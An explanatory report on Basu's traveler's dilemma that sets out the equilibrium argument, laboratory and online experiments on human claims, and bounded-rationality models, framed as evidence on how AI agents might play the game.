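# The Traveler's Dilemma and Bounded Rationality as Evidence on How AI Agents Will Act

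## What is the traveler's dilemma, and what does the rational-agent model predict?

The traveler's dilemma is a game for two players. Each names a sum of money, the smaller sum sets what both receive, and whoever named it collects a small bonus at the other's expense. The economist Kaushik Basu introduced the game in 1994, in a paper subtitled *Paradoxes of Rationality in Game Theory*. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and by its standard methods, both players should name the lowest sum allowed. Hardly anyone does. People mostly name sums near the top and earn more as a result, so the game has become a favorite test of economists' idea of a rational agent.

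*The Traveler's Dilemma*, Basu's 2007 retelling of the story for general readers in Scientific American, describes two travelers, Lucy and Pete, who bought identical antiques on a remote Pacific island. The airline damaged both antiques. Its manager doesn't know what they cost and assumes the travelers would exaggerate if he simply asked, so he has each of them write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100 without conferring. If the numbers match, he pays each traveler that amount. If they differ, he takes the lower number as the true price and pays it to both, adding $2 for the traveler who wrote it as a reward for honesty and deducting $2 from the other as a punishment. If Lucy writes 46 and Pete writes 100, she gets $48 and he gets $44.

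Call the number a player writes a claim, and call the $2 the bonus, R. A player who claims x against a claim of y receives

- x, if x = y;
- x + R, if x < y;
- y − R, if x > y.

The bonus only moves money from one traveler to the other, so the airline always pays twice the lower claim, which is $200 if both claim $100 and $4 if both claim $2. Both travelers therefore want the lower claim to be high, and each wants to be the one who made it. Here is one corner of the table of Lucy's payoffs when R is 2.

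| Lucy's claim | Pete claims 100 | Pete claims 99 | Pete claims 98 | Pete claims 3 | Pete claims 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 101 | 99 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

### The rational agent and the best response

Economists usually predict choices with what this report calls the rational-agent model. In this model, an agent has consistent preferences and beliefs, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff, judged by those preferences and beliefs. The expected payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each possible outcome, each multiplied by the probability the agent gives that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists conditions under which an agent will choose exactly as if maximizing this sum: it can rank any two gambles, its rankings are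 never circular, and it meets two further technical requirements.

The rational-agent model does not require selfishness. If Lucy cared about Pete's money as much as her own, she could rationally claim 100. The standard analysis of the game also assumes that each traveler cares only about their own money, as does the rest of this section.

A best response is the action that earns a player the most, given what the other player does or what she expects him to do. If Lucy is sure that Pete will claim 100, her best response is 99, which pays $101. If he claims n, matching him pays n, going above him pays n − R, and undercutting him by one pays n − 1 + R. Every further dollar of undercutting costs her a dollar. So when R is above 1, her best response is to undercut him by one, unless n is 2, the lowest claim allowed, in which case she should claim 2 as well.

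### From 100 down to 2

Lucy first considers claiming 100. Then she notices that if Pete claims 100, she would earn an extra dollar by claiming 99. Pete can notice this too, and if he is going to claim 99, she does better with 98. The same reasoning leads them to 97, then 96, and so on until both claim 2. Each receives $2, though each would have received $100 if both had claimed 100.

*Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) makes this argument more rigorously, in terms of dominance. One action weakly dominates another if it never pays less, whatever the other player does, and sometimes pays more. For Lucy, claiming $99 weakly dominates claiming $100. If Pete claims $98 or less, she gets the same from either. If he claims $99, she gets $99 by matching him and $97 by claiming $100. If he claims $100, she gets $101 by claiming $99 and $100 by matching him. The same is true for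 Pete, so both players can rule out claiming $100.

At first, 98 does not dominate 99, because it earns a dollar less against a claim of 100. Once 100 is deleted, 98 dominates 99 just as 99 dominated 100. After each deletion, the highest remaining claim can be deleted in the same way, until only 3 and 2 remain after 97 deletions. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018) observe in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* that the remaining game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. A claim of 2 earns $4 instead of $3 against a claim of 3, and $2 instead of nothing against a claim of 2.

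The full game has no choice that is always best. If the other player claims 4 or more, Lucy should claim more than 2. A player in a prisoner's dilemma can choose correctly without considering what the other is thinking, but in the traveler's dilemma a claim of 2 is correct only for someone who holds a particular view of the other player. Most of the game's difficulty comes from this dependence.

The pair (2, 2) is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices in which neither player could gain by changing only their own. If one player alone raises their claim from 2, they get nothing instead of $2. In every other pair, at least one player could gain by changing their claim. If the claims are equal and above 2, either player gains by undercutting the other. If the claims differ, the higher claimant gains by matching the lower claim.

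The elimination argument is inconsistent, because it drops 100 on the grounds that Pete might claim 99 or 100, yet its later deletions assume he will claim neither. This problem affects weak dominance generally, and Halpern and Pass cite a standard textbook on it. It is harmless in this game because an argument from beliefs reaches the same conclusion. Let m be the highest claim Lucy thinks Pete might make, and suppose m is above 2. Claiming m is better than claiming more, which would make her the higher claimant for certain. Claiming m − 1 is better still, because it pays the same as m if Pete claims less than m − 1, R more if he claims m − 1, and R − 1 more if he claims m. A rational player therefore always claims less than the highest claim she thinks the other player might make.

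It follows that no belief whatever makes 100 a best response. In the vocabulary of dominance, some random mixture of lower claims pays strictly more than 100 on average against every claim Pete could make. (The mixture that Leonardos and Melolidakis offer, 99 with a small chance of 2, actually falls short against a claim of 98. Spreading rapidly shrinking probabilities over 99, 98, 97 and so on down to 2 repairs it, and their conclusion stands.)

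### Why the size of the bonus makes no difference

The prediction is the same for any bonus R above $1. Undercutting a claim of n by 1 pays n − 1 + R, which exceeds n whenever R is above 1, so the unraveling also works with a bonus of 20 or 50. At exactly 1, undercutting gains nothing and any pair of equal claims is an equilibrium. Above 1, (2, 2) is the only equilibrium, and Halpern and Pass point out that the other standard solution concepts are equally insensitive to the bonus. If claims run from a lowest value L to a highest value H, the same reasoning predicts that both players claim L. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) uses a version with claims from 2 to 11 and also finds (2, 2) as the only equilibrium.

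Experimenters can therefore raise or lower the bonus, R, without changing the prediction. If claims change, something outside the equilibrium analysis must have changed them. That may be the amount a player loses by being undercut. Suppose Lucy claims $100 and Pete claims $99. With a bonus of $2, Lucy receives $97, three dollars less than she hoped for. With a bonus of $50, she receives $49.

### Why Basu called it a paradox

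Basu accepted the arithmetic, but he wrote in 1994 that "all intuition seems to militate against all formal reasoning in the traveler's dilemma" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Traveler's Dilemma*, 2013). He saw "something very rational about rejecting (2, 2)" and expecting one's opponent to reject it too. He posed the problem of explaining how players could do this even when each is rational and knows that the other is.

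In earlier paradoxes of this kind, such as the centipede game, players move in turn. *Satisficing Equilibrium* notes that Basu's game has no sequential play. This matters because when players take turns, one may see the other make a move that a rational player should never make, and theorists disagree about what she should then believe. A defender of the standard theory can attribute the paradox to that disagreement. That defense doesn't apply to Basu's game, because Lucy and Pete each write one number without observing any moves.

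In a 2007 Scientific American article, Basu went further. He granted that altruism, social habit and bad reasoning probably explain most of what ordinary people do in the game, but he doubted that many players would choose 2 even without them. If two clever and ruthless players each expect the other to claim a number from 90 to 99, neither should claim 99, since 98 does at least as well against every number in that range. But both can work this out, which rules out 99, and the same reasoning then rules out 98 and eventually every other number in the range. Basu concluded that the set of large numbers a ruthless player might logically choose has no definite boundary. He said he would claim something like 95 himself, trusting his opponent to do something similar and to ignore the case for going one lower. He called this a kind of meta-rationality and admitted that it is hard to formalize.

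Basu's proposed solution is weak as a theory. If Lucy really expects the other player to claim 95, claiming 94 pays her a dollar more, and the only reason given for not doing so is that both players do well when neither undercuts the other. His explanation of the problem is more useful than his solution.

### Being rational, and being sure that the other player is

In the Scientific American sidebar *Game Theory vs. Ordinary Decision Theory*, Basu blamed the assumption that rationality is common knowledge, which game theorists seldom state. Under this assumption, Lucy and Pete are rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Basu compared the assumption to the set of all sets, which early set theorists took for granted until they traced several paradoxes to it.

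This assumption has very different consequences from the assumption that Lucy and Pete are merely rational. A rational player claims less than the highest claim she thinks possible, so a rational Lucy will not claim 100. Rationality alone rules out only that one of the ninety-nine possible claims, because each of the others is a best response to some claim Pete might make: 99 if she expects him to claim 100, 98 if she expects 99, and so on.

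To go any lower, Lucy needs beliefs about Pete. If she is certain that he is rational, she knows he will claim at most 99, so she claims at most 98. If she is also certain that he is certain that she is rational, her maximum falls to 97. Each further layer of certainty lowers it by a dollar, so it takes ninety-seven layers, on top of her own rationality, to bring her to 2. *Uncommon Belief in Rationality* (2024) counts layers the same way in a three-player guessing game, where the first round of elimination requires only that each player be rational and every later round requires one more layer of belief about the others. The general result is called the fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory. As stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), if players are rational and commonly believe one another to be rational, they will choose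 only actions that survive the repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. In the traveler's dilemma, the only action that survives is claiming 2.

High claims can be rational if we drop the assumption that both players know they are both rational, know that they both know it, and so on. Suppose Lucy and Pete each expect the other to claim 98. Each best-responds with 97 and collects $97, which is $95 more than in equilibrium. Both are rational, though mistaken about what the other will claim. Or suppose Lucy thinks every claim from 90 to 100 is equally likely. With a bonus of 2, her expected payoff is highest at 96 or 97, at about $93.70. Claiming 2 would earn her only $4, so doing that would violate the rational-agent model, because given her beliefs she would be giving up almost $90.

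A little doubt about the other player is enough to make a high claim better than the equilibrium claim of 2. Suppose Lucy is nearly sure that Pete will claim 2 but thinks there is a small chance he will claim 100. If she claims 99 instead of 2, she loses $2 in the likely case and gains $97 in the unlikely one, so 99 is the better claim if the chance of his claiming 100 is above 2/99, or about 2 percent. For a general bonus R, the threshold is R/(97 + R). With a bonus of 50 it is 34 percent, assuming the airline could collect the $48 that an undercut traveler would then owe. The size of the bonus therefore has no effect on the equilibrium, but it has a large effect on how sure a player must be that the other will claim 2 before claiming 2 is the better choice.

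The equilibrium prediction can also be derived without common knowledge of rationality. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, proved that if both players in a two-player game know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know what the other expects, their expectations form a Nash equilibrium. Lucy and Pete did not meet these conditions when they each claimed 97. If Lucy had known that Pete expected her to claim 98, she would have known that he would claim 97. But it is demanding to assume that players know a stranger's expectations, particularly in a one-shot game, which they play only once.

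Adam Brandenburger used that theorem in a letter responding to Basu's article, a longer version of which appears in Scientific American's *Traveler's Dilemma and a new kind of formal reasoning in game theory*. He wrote that the players' rationality is "far from sufficient" for Nash equilibrium, so what people do in Basu's game conflicts with Nash equilibrium but not with game theory as a whole. He was right about the theorem, but his defense of game theory goes a little too far, because in this game the weaker assumption of common belief in rationality is enough to yield 2. Anyone who calls high claims rational has to give up that assumption as well. Theorists are still trying to close the gap between rationality and equilibrium play. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) addresses this gap in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain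 is always the other's loss, and proposes a justification for equilibrium play that doesn't require knowing that the opponent is rational. The traveler's dilemma is not zero-sum, since the total paid out varies from $4 to $200.

### Bounded rationality, and the question about machines

One can also doubt that players are fully rational. Herbert Simon raised that doubt in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* in 1955, long before Basu's game. He wrote that the "economic man" of the textbooks has ample knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences and the computing skill to find the best option open to him. Simon wanted to replace this figure with a kind of rational behavior that fits the information and computing power that "organisms, including man" actually possess. In the middle of a chess game, for example, sixteen moves, eight a side, allow roughly 10^24 legal variations, but Simon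 could cut the number he had to examine to under a hundred by looking only for a clearly winning line. Two years later he named the idea bounded rationality, meaning choice that allows for the decision-maker's limits. *Rationality, bounded* (Simon, 2008) divides these into limits of knowledge and limits of computational capacity. Theorists have since built formal models of such limited reasoning, several of which predict high claims in the traveler's dilemma.

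I think the limit on knowledge is the more important of the two in Basu's game, because the arithmetic is easy but a player can't tell what the other player is thinking.

 Simon wrote about organisms, and whether either limit binds a machine in the same way is an open matter.

An AI agent, a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal with little human direction, could take Lucy's place. If it is rational, and rationality is common knowledge between it and its opponent, it will claim 2 whatever the bonus. If we assume only that it is rational, it may claim anything from 2 to 99, depending on what it expects. If its reasoning has bounds like those of people, it may claim near the maximum when the bonus is small and less as the bonus grows. Its training may also have given it habits that fit none of these descriptions. Computing power alone does not determine which description fits. A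 computer can run through all the deletions in well under a second, but claiming 2 is a good choice only against an opponent who is very likely to claim 2 as well.

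## How do people play the game?

In 1999, Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt published a laboratory experiment on the size of the bonus. They expected it to have a large effect on what people do, even though it doesn't change the equilibrium. Holt later described the design for students in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*. Each session had 10 to 12 people, who claimed amounts from 80 cents, the equilibrium claim, to $2.00. The experimenters paired them at random in each of ten rounds, then changed the bonus and ran a second part. The bonus took six values, from 5 cents to 80 cents.

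In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt list the average claims in the last three rounds. The right-hand column below shows where each average falls between the equilibrium (0 percent) and the highest claim allowed (100 percent).

| Bonus R (cents) | Average claim (cents) | Position in the range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | 96% |
| 10 | 186 | 88% |
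| 20 | 119 | 33% |
| 25 | 138 | 48% |
| 50 | 85 | 4% |
| 80 | 81 | 1% |

The averages for 20 and 25 cents are in the wrong order. Different groups played at different bonuses, and the sessions were so small that a few unusual players could have caused this. The overall effect of the bonus is significant at the 1 percent level.

The gap between claims with small and large bonuses grew with practice. When the bonus was 5 cents, the average claim began at about 180, reached 196 by the fifth round and stayed above 190. When it was 80 cents, the average began at about 120 and came close to the equilibrium of 80 in the last four rounds. Claims with a 50-cent bonus started somewhat higher and also ended near the equilibrium, while those with 20-cent and 25-cent bonuses fluctuated between 100 and 150. Claims converged to the equilibrium only when the bonus was large and moved further from it when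 the bonus was small, although Goeree and Holt describe a common view among game theorists that behavior will eventually converge under the right conditions.

A machine that plays the game as people do has to make claims near the top of the range when the bonus is small, and its claims have to fall toward the equilibrium when the bonus is large. Whether a bonus is small or large depends on the range of claims, which runs from 80 to 200 cents. A bonus of 5 cents is 4 percent of that range, and a bonus of 50 cents is 42 percent.

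### Playing only once

People who play ten rounds can learn what others do. To see how people play without that experience, Goeree and Holt had 50 economics undergraduates at the University of Virginia each play the game once with a bonus of 5 cents and once with a bonus of 180 cents. Claims could range from 180 to 300 cents. The students played unrelated games in between, and the order of the two bonuses alternated from session to session. Before playing, they made up numerical examples to check that they understood the payoffs. They earned about $35 on average for the whole two-hour session.

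With the bonus at 180 cents, close to 80 percent of the students claimed 180, the equilibrium amount, and the average claim was 201. With the bonus at 5 cents, the average claim was 280. Goeree and Holt write that roughly the same fraction then chose the highest possible claim, but their chart groups claims into ten-cent bands, so it doesn't show how many students claimed exactly 300. Rubinstein gives a finer breakdown of the same 50 answers in *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning*. Half of the students claimed exactly 300, and another 24 percent claimed between 295 and 299. The distinction matters because 300, unlike 299, is never a best response for a selfish player.

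The two bonuses in this experiment, 5 and 180, are very far apart. Suppose a student thinks the other will claim either 180 or 300. With a bonus of 5, claiming 299 is better than claiming 180 if the chance of a 300 is above 4 percent, but with a bonus of 180 that chance has to be above 60 percent. A bonus of 180 is also larger than the gap between the lowest and highest possible claims, and anyone who claims more than an opponent who claims 180 receives nothing. Goeree and Holt therefore tested two extremes, and the 1999 experiment is the better guide to bonuses in between.

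Rubinstein put the 5-dollar version of this game to far more people, through a website he had built for teaching game theory. One group was 2,985 people, mostly students and faculty, who were about to attend his public lecture on John Nash. The other was 1,573 students whose teachers had assigned the question in a course. Both groups played for imaginary dollars. The site also recorded how many seconds each person took to answer, without telling them.

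| Claim | Goeree and Holt's paid students | Lecture audiences | Course students | Median time, lectures | Median time, courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 8% | 13% | 20% | 87 s | 99 s |
| 181–294 | 18% | 14% | 17% | 70 s | 79 s |
| 295–299 | 24% | 17% | 16% | 96 s | 118 s |
| 300 | 50% | 55% | 46% | 72 s | 80 s |

The three distributions are similar, so it seems to make little difference whether people play for a few real dollars or for none. This is somewhat reassuring about the web samples, though it doesn't show what people would do with a month's salary at stake. The equilibrium claim of 180 does badly against these respondents. Against a random member of the lecture audience, it would earn about $184, while a claim of 300 would earn roughly $270.

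Rubinstein calls 300 the instinctive answer, since people gave it quickly. He thinks those who answered between 295 and 299 reasoned along the lines of "he will choose 300, so I will choose 299", which takes longer. Those who answered between 181 and 294, he believes, mostly just picked a number. He finds 180 harder to classify because some people probably worked it out, and others remembered it from a course.

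This reading is plausible but partly circular. Rubinstein says that for this game he had to do some "reverse engineering", using the response times themselves to help decide which answers were instinctive, so the times aren't independent proof that 300 is a gut response. He also didn't assign people to answer quickly or slowly, so the fast and slow groups may have differed in other ways. Still, people who claimed 299 or a little less took much longer than people who claimed 300, which makes it unlikely that everyone near the top chose their claim in the same way.

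### Game theorists

In *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005) tested people who had certainly seen the argument for the lowest claim, so unfamiliarity with it could not explain any high claims they made. They invited members of the Game Theory Society, an international association of specialists, to enter a one-shot contest. Each entrant submitted a strategy, either a single number or a random mixture of numbers, and a belief about the average strategy of the other entrants. According to a University of Groningen account of the contest, the entrants had to state their beliefs first. One entrant would receive a prize based on how well their strategy performed, and another would receive a prize for the accuracy of their belief.

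In *The Travelers Dilemma*, the blogger Adam Nash (2007) gives the distribution of choices from Basu's Scientific American article. Of the 51 entrants, 45 chose a single number from 2 to 100. Only 3 of those 45 chose 2, while 10 chose 100, 23 chose a number from 95 to 99, and the other 9 chose numbers from 3 to 94. Claiming 95 against a random one of these 45 would earn more than $70 on average, while claiming 2 could never earn more than $4.

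These entrants knew the theory, so ignorance of it can't explain their claims. They also knew their colleagues, and a game theorist who expects other game theorists to claim around 98 has good reason to claim 97. The ten who claimed 100 are harder to explain because, as Becker and colleagues point out, that claim is strictly dominated. But there was only one prize for performance among 51 people, so few entrants can have felt that an extra dollar in the game was worth much thought.

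Expertise can even lower a player's earnings if it makes the player too cautious. Holt put a version of the game online in which visitors play five rounds against claims that law students at the University of Virginia had made earlier. Claims can range from 80 to 200 cents, the bonus is 10 cents, and the law students' claims averaged around 180. One visitor, a Nobel laureate in economics, kept his claims near 130 and earned about 25 percent less than the law student who had faced the same sequence of claims.

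### Whose bonus matters

Raising the bonus affects Lucy in two ways. She gains more by undercutting Pete and loses more if he undercuts her. Pete's incentives change in the same way, which gives her a reason to expect a lower claim from him. *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* (Becchetti, Basu and Stanca, 2011) separated these effects by using four versions of the game, covering every combination of low and high bonuses for the two players.

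Raising only a player's own bonus lowered claims as much as raising both players' bonuses. Raising the other player's bonus lowered claims when the player's own bonus was low, but not when it was high.

A player who thought carefully about her opponent would pay attention to his bonus in both cases, because it changes what he could lose by claiming a high amount. People seem to have looked mainly at what they themselves could lose. *Individual and Group Behaviours in the Traveller's Dilemma* (Morone and Morone, 2012) summarizes two further findings from the same experiment. When the two bonuses differed, the claims people expected were inconsistent with the claims people made. Judging by the strategies players described, risk aversion (a preference for a safe sum over a gamble with the same average payoff) explained much of the change in claims between versions.

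### Two heads

Morone and Morone ran an experiment at the University of Bari in November 2008 and published a version in a journal in 2014, with Germani as third author. Their students claimed between 40 and 200 units, worth a euro cent each, in each of ten rounds with random partners. The bonus was 2, 25 or 40 units. In some sessions individuals made the claims, and in others anonymous pairs of students discussed each claim by computer and submitted it jointly. Each combination of bonus size and session type had 20 decision-makers.

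Individuals' first claims did not differ by a statistically significant amount across bonuses. The medians were 99.5, 124.5 and 118.5 for bonuses of 2, 25 and 40. Claims then rose by an average of 3.8 units a round when the bonus was 2 and 1.6 when it was 25, but fell by 5 when it was 40. By the end, the typical individual's claim was near the maximum with a bonus of 2 and near the equilibrium with a bonus of 40.

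The similar first claims count against the idea that people grasp the importance of the bonus immediately. Goeree and Holt found a large effect in one-shot play, but they compared a bonus of 4 percent of the range with one of 150 percent, and the same students saw both. At Bari the largest bonus was a quarter of the range, and each student saw only one bonus size. The effect may appear only when the bonus is extreme or people have some experience.

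Pairs of students claimed much less than individuals from the start. Their median first claims were 65, 58.5 and 64. With a bonus of 40 they soon reached the equilibrium, and with a bonus of 25 they drifted down toward it. With a bonus of 2 their median rose toward the maximum, as it had for individuals, but the claims remained widely scattered. About 40 percent of the pairs stayed close to the equilibrium throughout, while the rest claimed near the bottom in one round and near the top in the next.

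Morone and Morone conclude that groups are more rational than individuals, by which they mean closer to Nash equilibrium. This is a narrow definition, because playing closer to equilibrium can earn less. Two individuals who both claim 99 receive 99 each, while two pairs who both claim 65 receive only 65 each. When the bonus is small and most opponents claim high amounts, a group that talks itself down toward 40 earns less than it would by claiming more.

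Holt's classroom data are at least consistent with the effect. Ten teams of two students played with the same range and 10-cent bonus as one of the 1999 groups. The teams' claims averaged 146 in the last round, while the 1999 group's averaged 186 over the last three. But the class met outdoors on a lawn, with the teams sitting in a semicircle, so the two sessions differed in many other ways.

Morone and Morone also tested whether people claim less in the laboratory because, unlike Basu's travelers, they have lost nothing of known value. They had some students earn 200 units in an unrelated task, then sent them to another room, where new experimenters who didn't know what the students had earned asked them to claim it under the rules of the traveler's dilemma. The honest claim was therefore 200, which was also the maximum, but this did not help the students coordinate on 200.

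### A hidden first move

The most recent experiment varied the order of play while keeping the payoffs and what the players knew about each other's choices the same. For *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, Capra, Holt and Lin (2025) recruited 108 participants at the Claremont Colleges in California between September and November 2025. Claims ran from 4 to 8 units in steps of 0.5, the bonus was 1, and the equilibrium was 4. Everyone played once simultaneously and once in sequence, with no feedback between the games. In the sequential game, the second player chose without seeing the first player's claim, so standard theory predicts that the order will make no difference.

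In simultaneous play the average claim was 5.94, about halfway up the range, and 26 percent of participants claimed the minimum. The individuals at Bari had also started about halfway up when their bonus was a quarter of the range, as it was here.

When the players moved in sequence, first movers claimed 5.57 on average and second movers claimed 6.14. Thirty-seven percent of first movers chose the minimum, compared with only 15 percent of second movers. Capra and colleagues had considered that first movers might act as if the second mover could see their claim. They would then expect to be undercut whatever they claimed, treat the penalty as unavoidable, and claim 8 to maximize the amount it was deducted from. First movers instead claimed less on average than second movers, and the researchers suggest that going first made them examine the game more carefully.

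The evidence for this is modest. Only 54 people went first. The difference between the two average claims has a p-value of 0.039, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 4 percent of the time if order had no effect. Comparing first movers' rate of minimum claims with the rate in simultaneous play gives a weaker result, with a p-value of 0.083. If the effect is real, people's claims depend on how the experimenter describes the game as well as on its payoffs. Anyone comparing people with machines would then need to give both the same description.

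### How much people differ

Average claims conceal wide variation between players. In Rubinstein's lecture audiences, more than half claimed the maximum, 13 percent claimed the minimum, and the rest claimed amounts in between. In Holt's class, claims still ranged from 110 to 200 after ten rounds of practice. Holt thinks this variation helped keep claims high because it made the best response hard to identify. If everyone had settled on 150, undercutting would have been easy.

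One of Holt's teams, which called itself K Squared, opened with the equilibrium claim of 80 and met an opponent who claimed 195. It then claimed 98, 96 and 130 in the next three rounds. The printed claims imply that it earned 394 cents over the four rounds, though Holt's text gives 409. Against the same opponents, claiming 80 every time would have earned 360 cents, and claiming 200 every time would have earned 489. The team with the highest earnings in the class claimed 177 on average.

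Part of this variation is stable. A chapter of *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022), written with David Freeman, describes an experiment in which each person played many versions of the game without learning any results. The highest and lowest allowed claims and the bonus changed between versions, which made it possible to infer how each person was reasoning. People differed in how many steps of reasoning they took and in their starting point, which was what they thought a player who wasn't reasoning strategically would claim.

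*Travelers' Types* (2011) studied the same variation by asking players to explain their choices. Some reasoned step by step about the other player, some had a target sum in mind, some wanted to beat their opponent, some worried about risk and the penalty, and some were drawn to a number that stood out. These explanations were consistent with how the same people behaved in other tests, so players probably did not just invent them afterward.

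A machine that plays like people has to match the spread of their claims as well as the average. With a bonus of 10 cents, a program that always claimed 186 would match the 1999 average, but a thousand copies of it would all make the same claim, while people's claims vary. The spread also depends on the bonus. When Goeree and Holt set it at 180 cents, nearly 80 percent of their students made the same claim.

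### Error, expectation or goodwill

These experiments are much better evidence of what people claim than of why. Suppose Lucy claims 300 cents in Goeree and Holt's game with the 5-cent bonus. She may have made a mistake, or not bothered to look for the best claim. She may expect the other player to claim a high amount. Or she may want both of them to do well, and be willing to give up a little money for it.

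Expectation alone can explain a claim of 299 or a little less, since 299 is the best response to 300. It can't explain 300 itself, which half of the students chose, but a small error or a very mild kindness would be enough to produce that claim. If the other player claims 300, Lucy gives up only 4 cents by claiming 300 instead of 299, and he gains 6 cents. If he claims 299, her choice of 300 over 299 loses her 5 cents. If he claims less than 299, she gets the same amount either way.

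Claims fall as the bonus rises, but all three explanations predict this, so varying the bonus, the main tool in this literature, doesn't separate them. With a bonus of 180, overclaiming is an expensive mistake, and it is reasonable to expect the other player to be cautious. Kindness is also more expensive, because Lucy would give up 179 cents by matching a claim of 300 instead of undercutting it.

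The fall doesn't show that people have followed the equilibrium argument, either. With a bonus of 180, a claim of 180 guarantees at least 180 cents, and any higher claim risks earning nothing. A student could choose 180 because it was safe, without considering the other player's reasoning. A machine that claims the minimum when the bonus is large may likewise not have followed the equilibrium argument.

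When the game is repeated, people might also make high claims to encourage the whole group to do the same. In a session of 10 to 12 people, each participant has only 9 to 11 possible partners over ten rounds, so she will probably meet some of them again. One-shot games remove this motive, but as Goeree and Holt acknowledge, people who have had no chance to learn are more likely to be confused.

Asking players what they expect helps somewhat. In the Game Theory Society contest, very few entrants both expected the equilibrium and played it. Entrants had to state their beliefs before choosing a strategy, so they were less likely to have invented those beliefs to justify their claims. Morone and Morone also describe a 2010 experiment by Chakravarty and colleagues in which players could send each other messages before choosing. Claims were highest when the messages could contain exact numbers,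 though players didn't have to claim the number they had sent. Such a message might raise the other player's expectations or create a sense of obligation, and this result doesn't show which explains the higher claims.

A cleaner test would pit players against a computer and tell them exactly how often it makes each claim. Nobody would benefit from their kindness, and they would not have to guess what their opponent would do. Any claim that still fell short of the best response would then be an error, or at least a sign that the player wanted something other than money. In Holt's online game, visitors play against recorded claims, so no living opponent gains from their generosity, but they still have to guess what the law students claimed.

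## Why do people claim so much more than the equilibrium?

Economists have several rival explanations for high claims. Each has to explain why people claim near the top when the bonus is small and near the bottom when it is large. Most can, because of simple arithmetic about when raising a claim by a dollar is profitable.

Suppose Lucy is thinking of claiming x + 1 instead of x. If Pete claims less than x, the change makes no difference to her. If he claims exactly x, she loses R, because she would have matched him and is now above him. If he claims x + 1, she gains a dollar but gives up the bonus, a change of 1 − R. If he claims anything higher, she gains a dollar. Weighting each case by its probability gives

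expected gain = P(Pete claims more than x) − R × P(Pete claims x or x + 1).

Lucy therefore does well with a high claim against someone whose claims vary widely, but badly against someone whose claim she can predict. The equilibrium argument assumes that she can predict it exactly. The larger the bonus, the more the other person's claims must vary for a high claim to be worthwhile.

### A few steps of reasoning

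In the level-k model, which Rosemarie Nagel, Dale Stahl and others developed in the 1990s, people reason about each other for only a few steps. A level-0 player chooses without any strategy and, in the usual version, picks every option equally often. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on.

A level-1 Lucy therefore thinks Pete is equally likely to claim any whole number from L to H. There are H − x numbers above x, so by the rule above, raising her claim from x to x + 1 increases her expected payoff when H − x is greater than 2R, that is, when x is below H − 2R. When x equals H − 2R, raising it by 1 leaves her expected payoff unchanged, so her best claims are H − 2R and H − 2R + 1. If H − 2R is below L, she claims L.

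A level-1 player makes the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to claim any whole number from 2 to 100. That reply is 96 or 97 when the bonus is 2, 60 or 61 when it is 20, and 2 when it is 50. With a bonus of 2, each further level of reasoning lowers the claim by only 1. If level-1 players claim 97, level-2 players claim 96 and level-3 players claim 95, and claims don't reach 2 until level 96.

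The model fits some of the one-shot data well. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, with claims from 180 to 300, a level-1 player would claim about 290 with the 5-cent bonus and 180 with the 180-cent bonus. The students averaged 280 and 201. The same rule gives 6 or 6.5 for the simultaneous game at the Claremont Colleges, where the average was 5.94.

Level-1 reasoning poorly predicts the individuals' first claims at Bari, which hardly depended on the bonus. Level-1 players would have claimed about 196 units with a bonus of 2, 150 with a bonus of 25 and 120 with a bonus of 40. With the smallest bonus, the typical student claimed almost 100 units less than predicted. The median first claims were all fairly close to 120, the average claim of someone picking numbers at random, so many of these students may not have been reasoning strategically in the first round.

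The model also depends heavily on what level-0 players do. If they naively claim the maximum instead of choosing at random, level-1 players claim H − 1 and level-2 players claim H − 2, whatever the bonus. This version fits the people in Rubinstein's samples who claimed 299 or slightly less, but its prediction of the same claims when the bonus is 180 is badly wrong. Claims fall as the bonus rises only if level-0 players are random. The traveler's dilemma chapter in *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* found that people differ in this starting point, so no single choice of level 0 is likely to fit everyone.

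In the cognitive hierarchy model, a variant that Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player expects a mixture of opponents from all the lower levels, so claims fall more slowly from one level to the next. With a bonus of 2, a level-2 player still claims 96. A level-3 player expects some opponents to claim 97 and some to claim 96. If she claims 95 instead of 96, she gains a dollar against those at 96 and loses a dollar against those at 97, so she claims 95 only if she thinks level-2 players outnumber level-1 players.

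### Cheap errors

Level-k players respond optimally to their beliefs about others, but those beliefs are usually wrong. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) instead modeled players who know how others behave on average but choose imperfectly. These players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and the more an error would lower their payoff, the less often they make it.

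In the most common version, the logit model, a player claims x with probability

P(x) = exp(λπ(x)) / Σ exp(λπ(z)),

where π(x) is the expected payoff from claiming x and the sum runs over every possible claim z. The number λ measures precision. When λ is 0, the player chooses at random, and as λ grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best action. In a quantal response equilibrium, the probabilities that this formula produces are the same ones that players used to work out their expected payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium exists and that it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors disappear.

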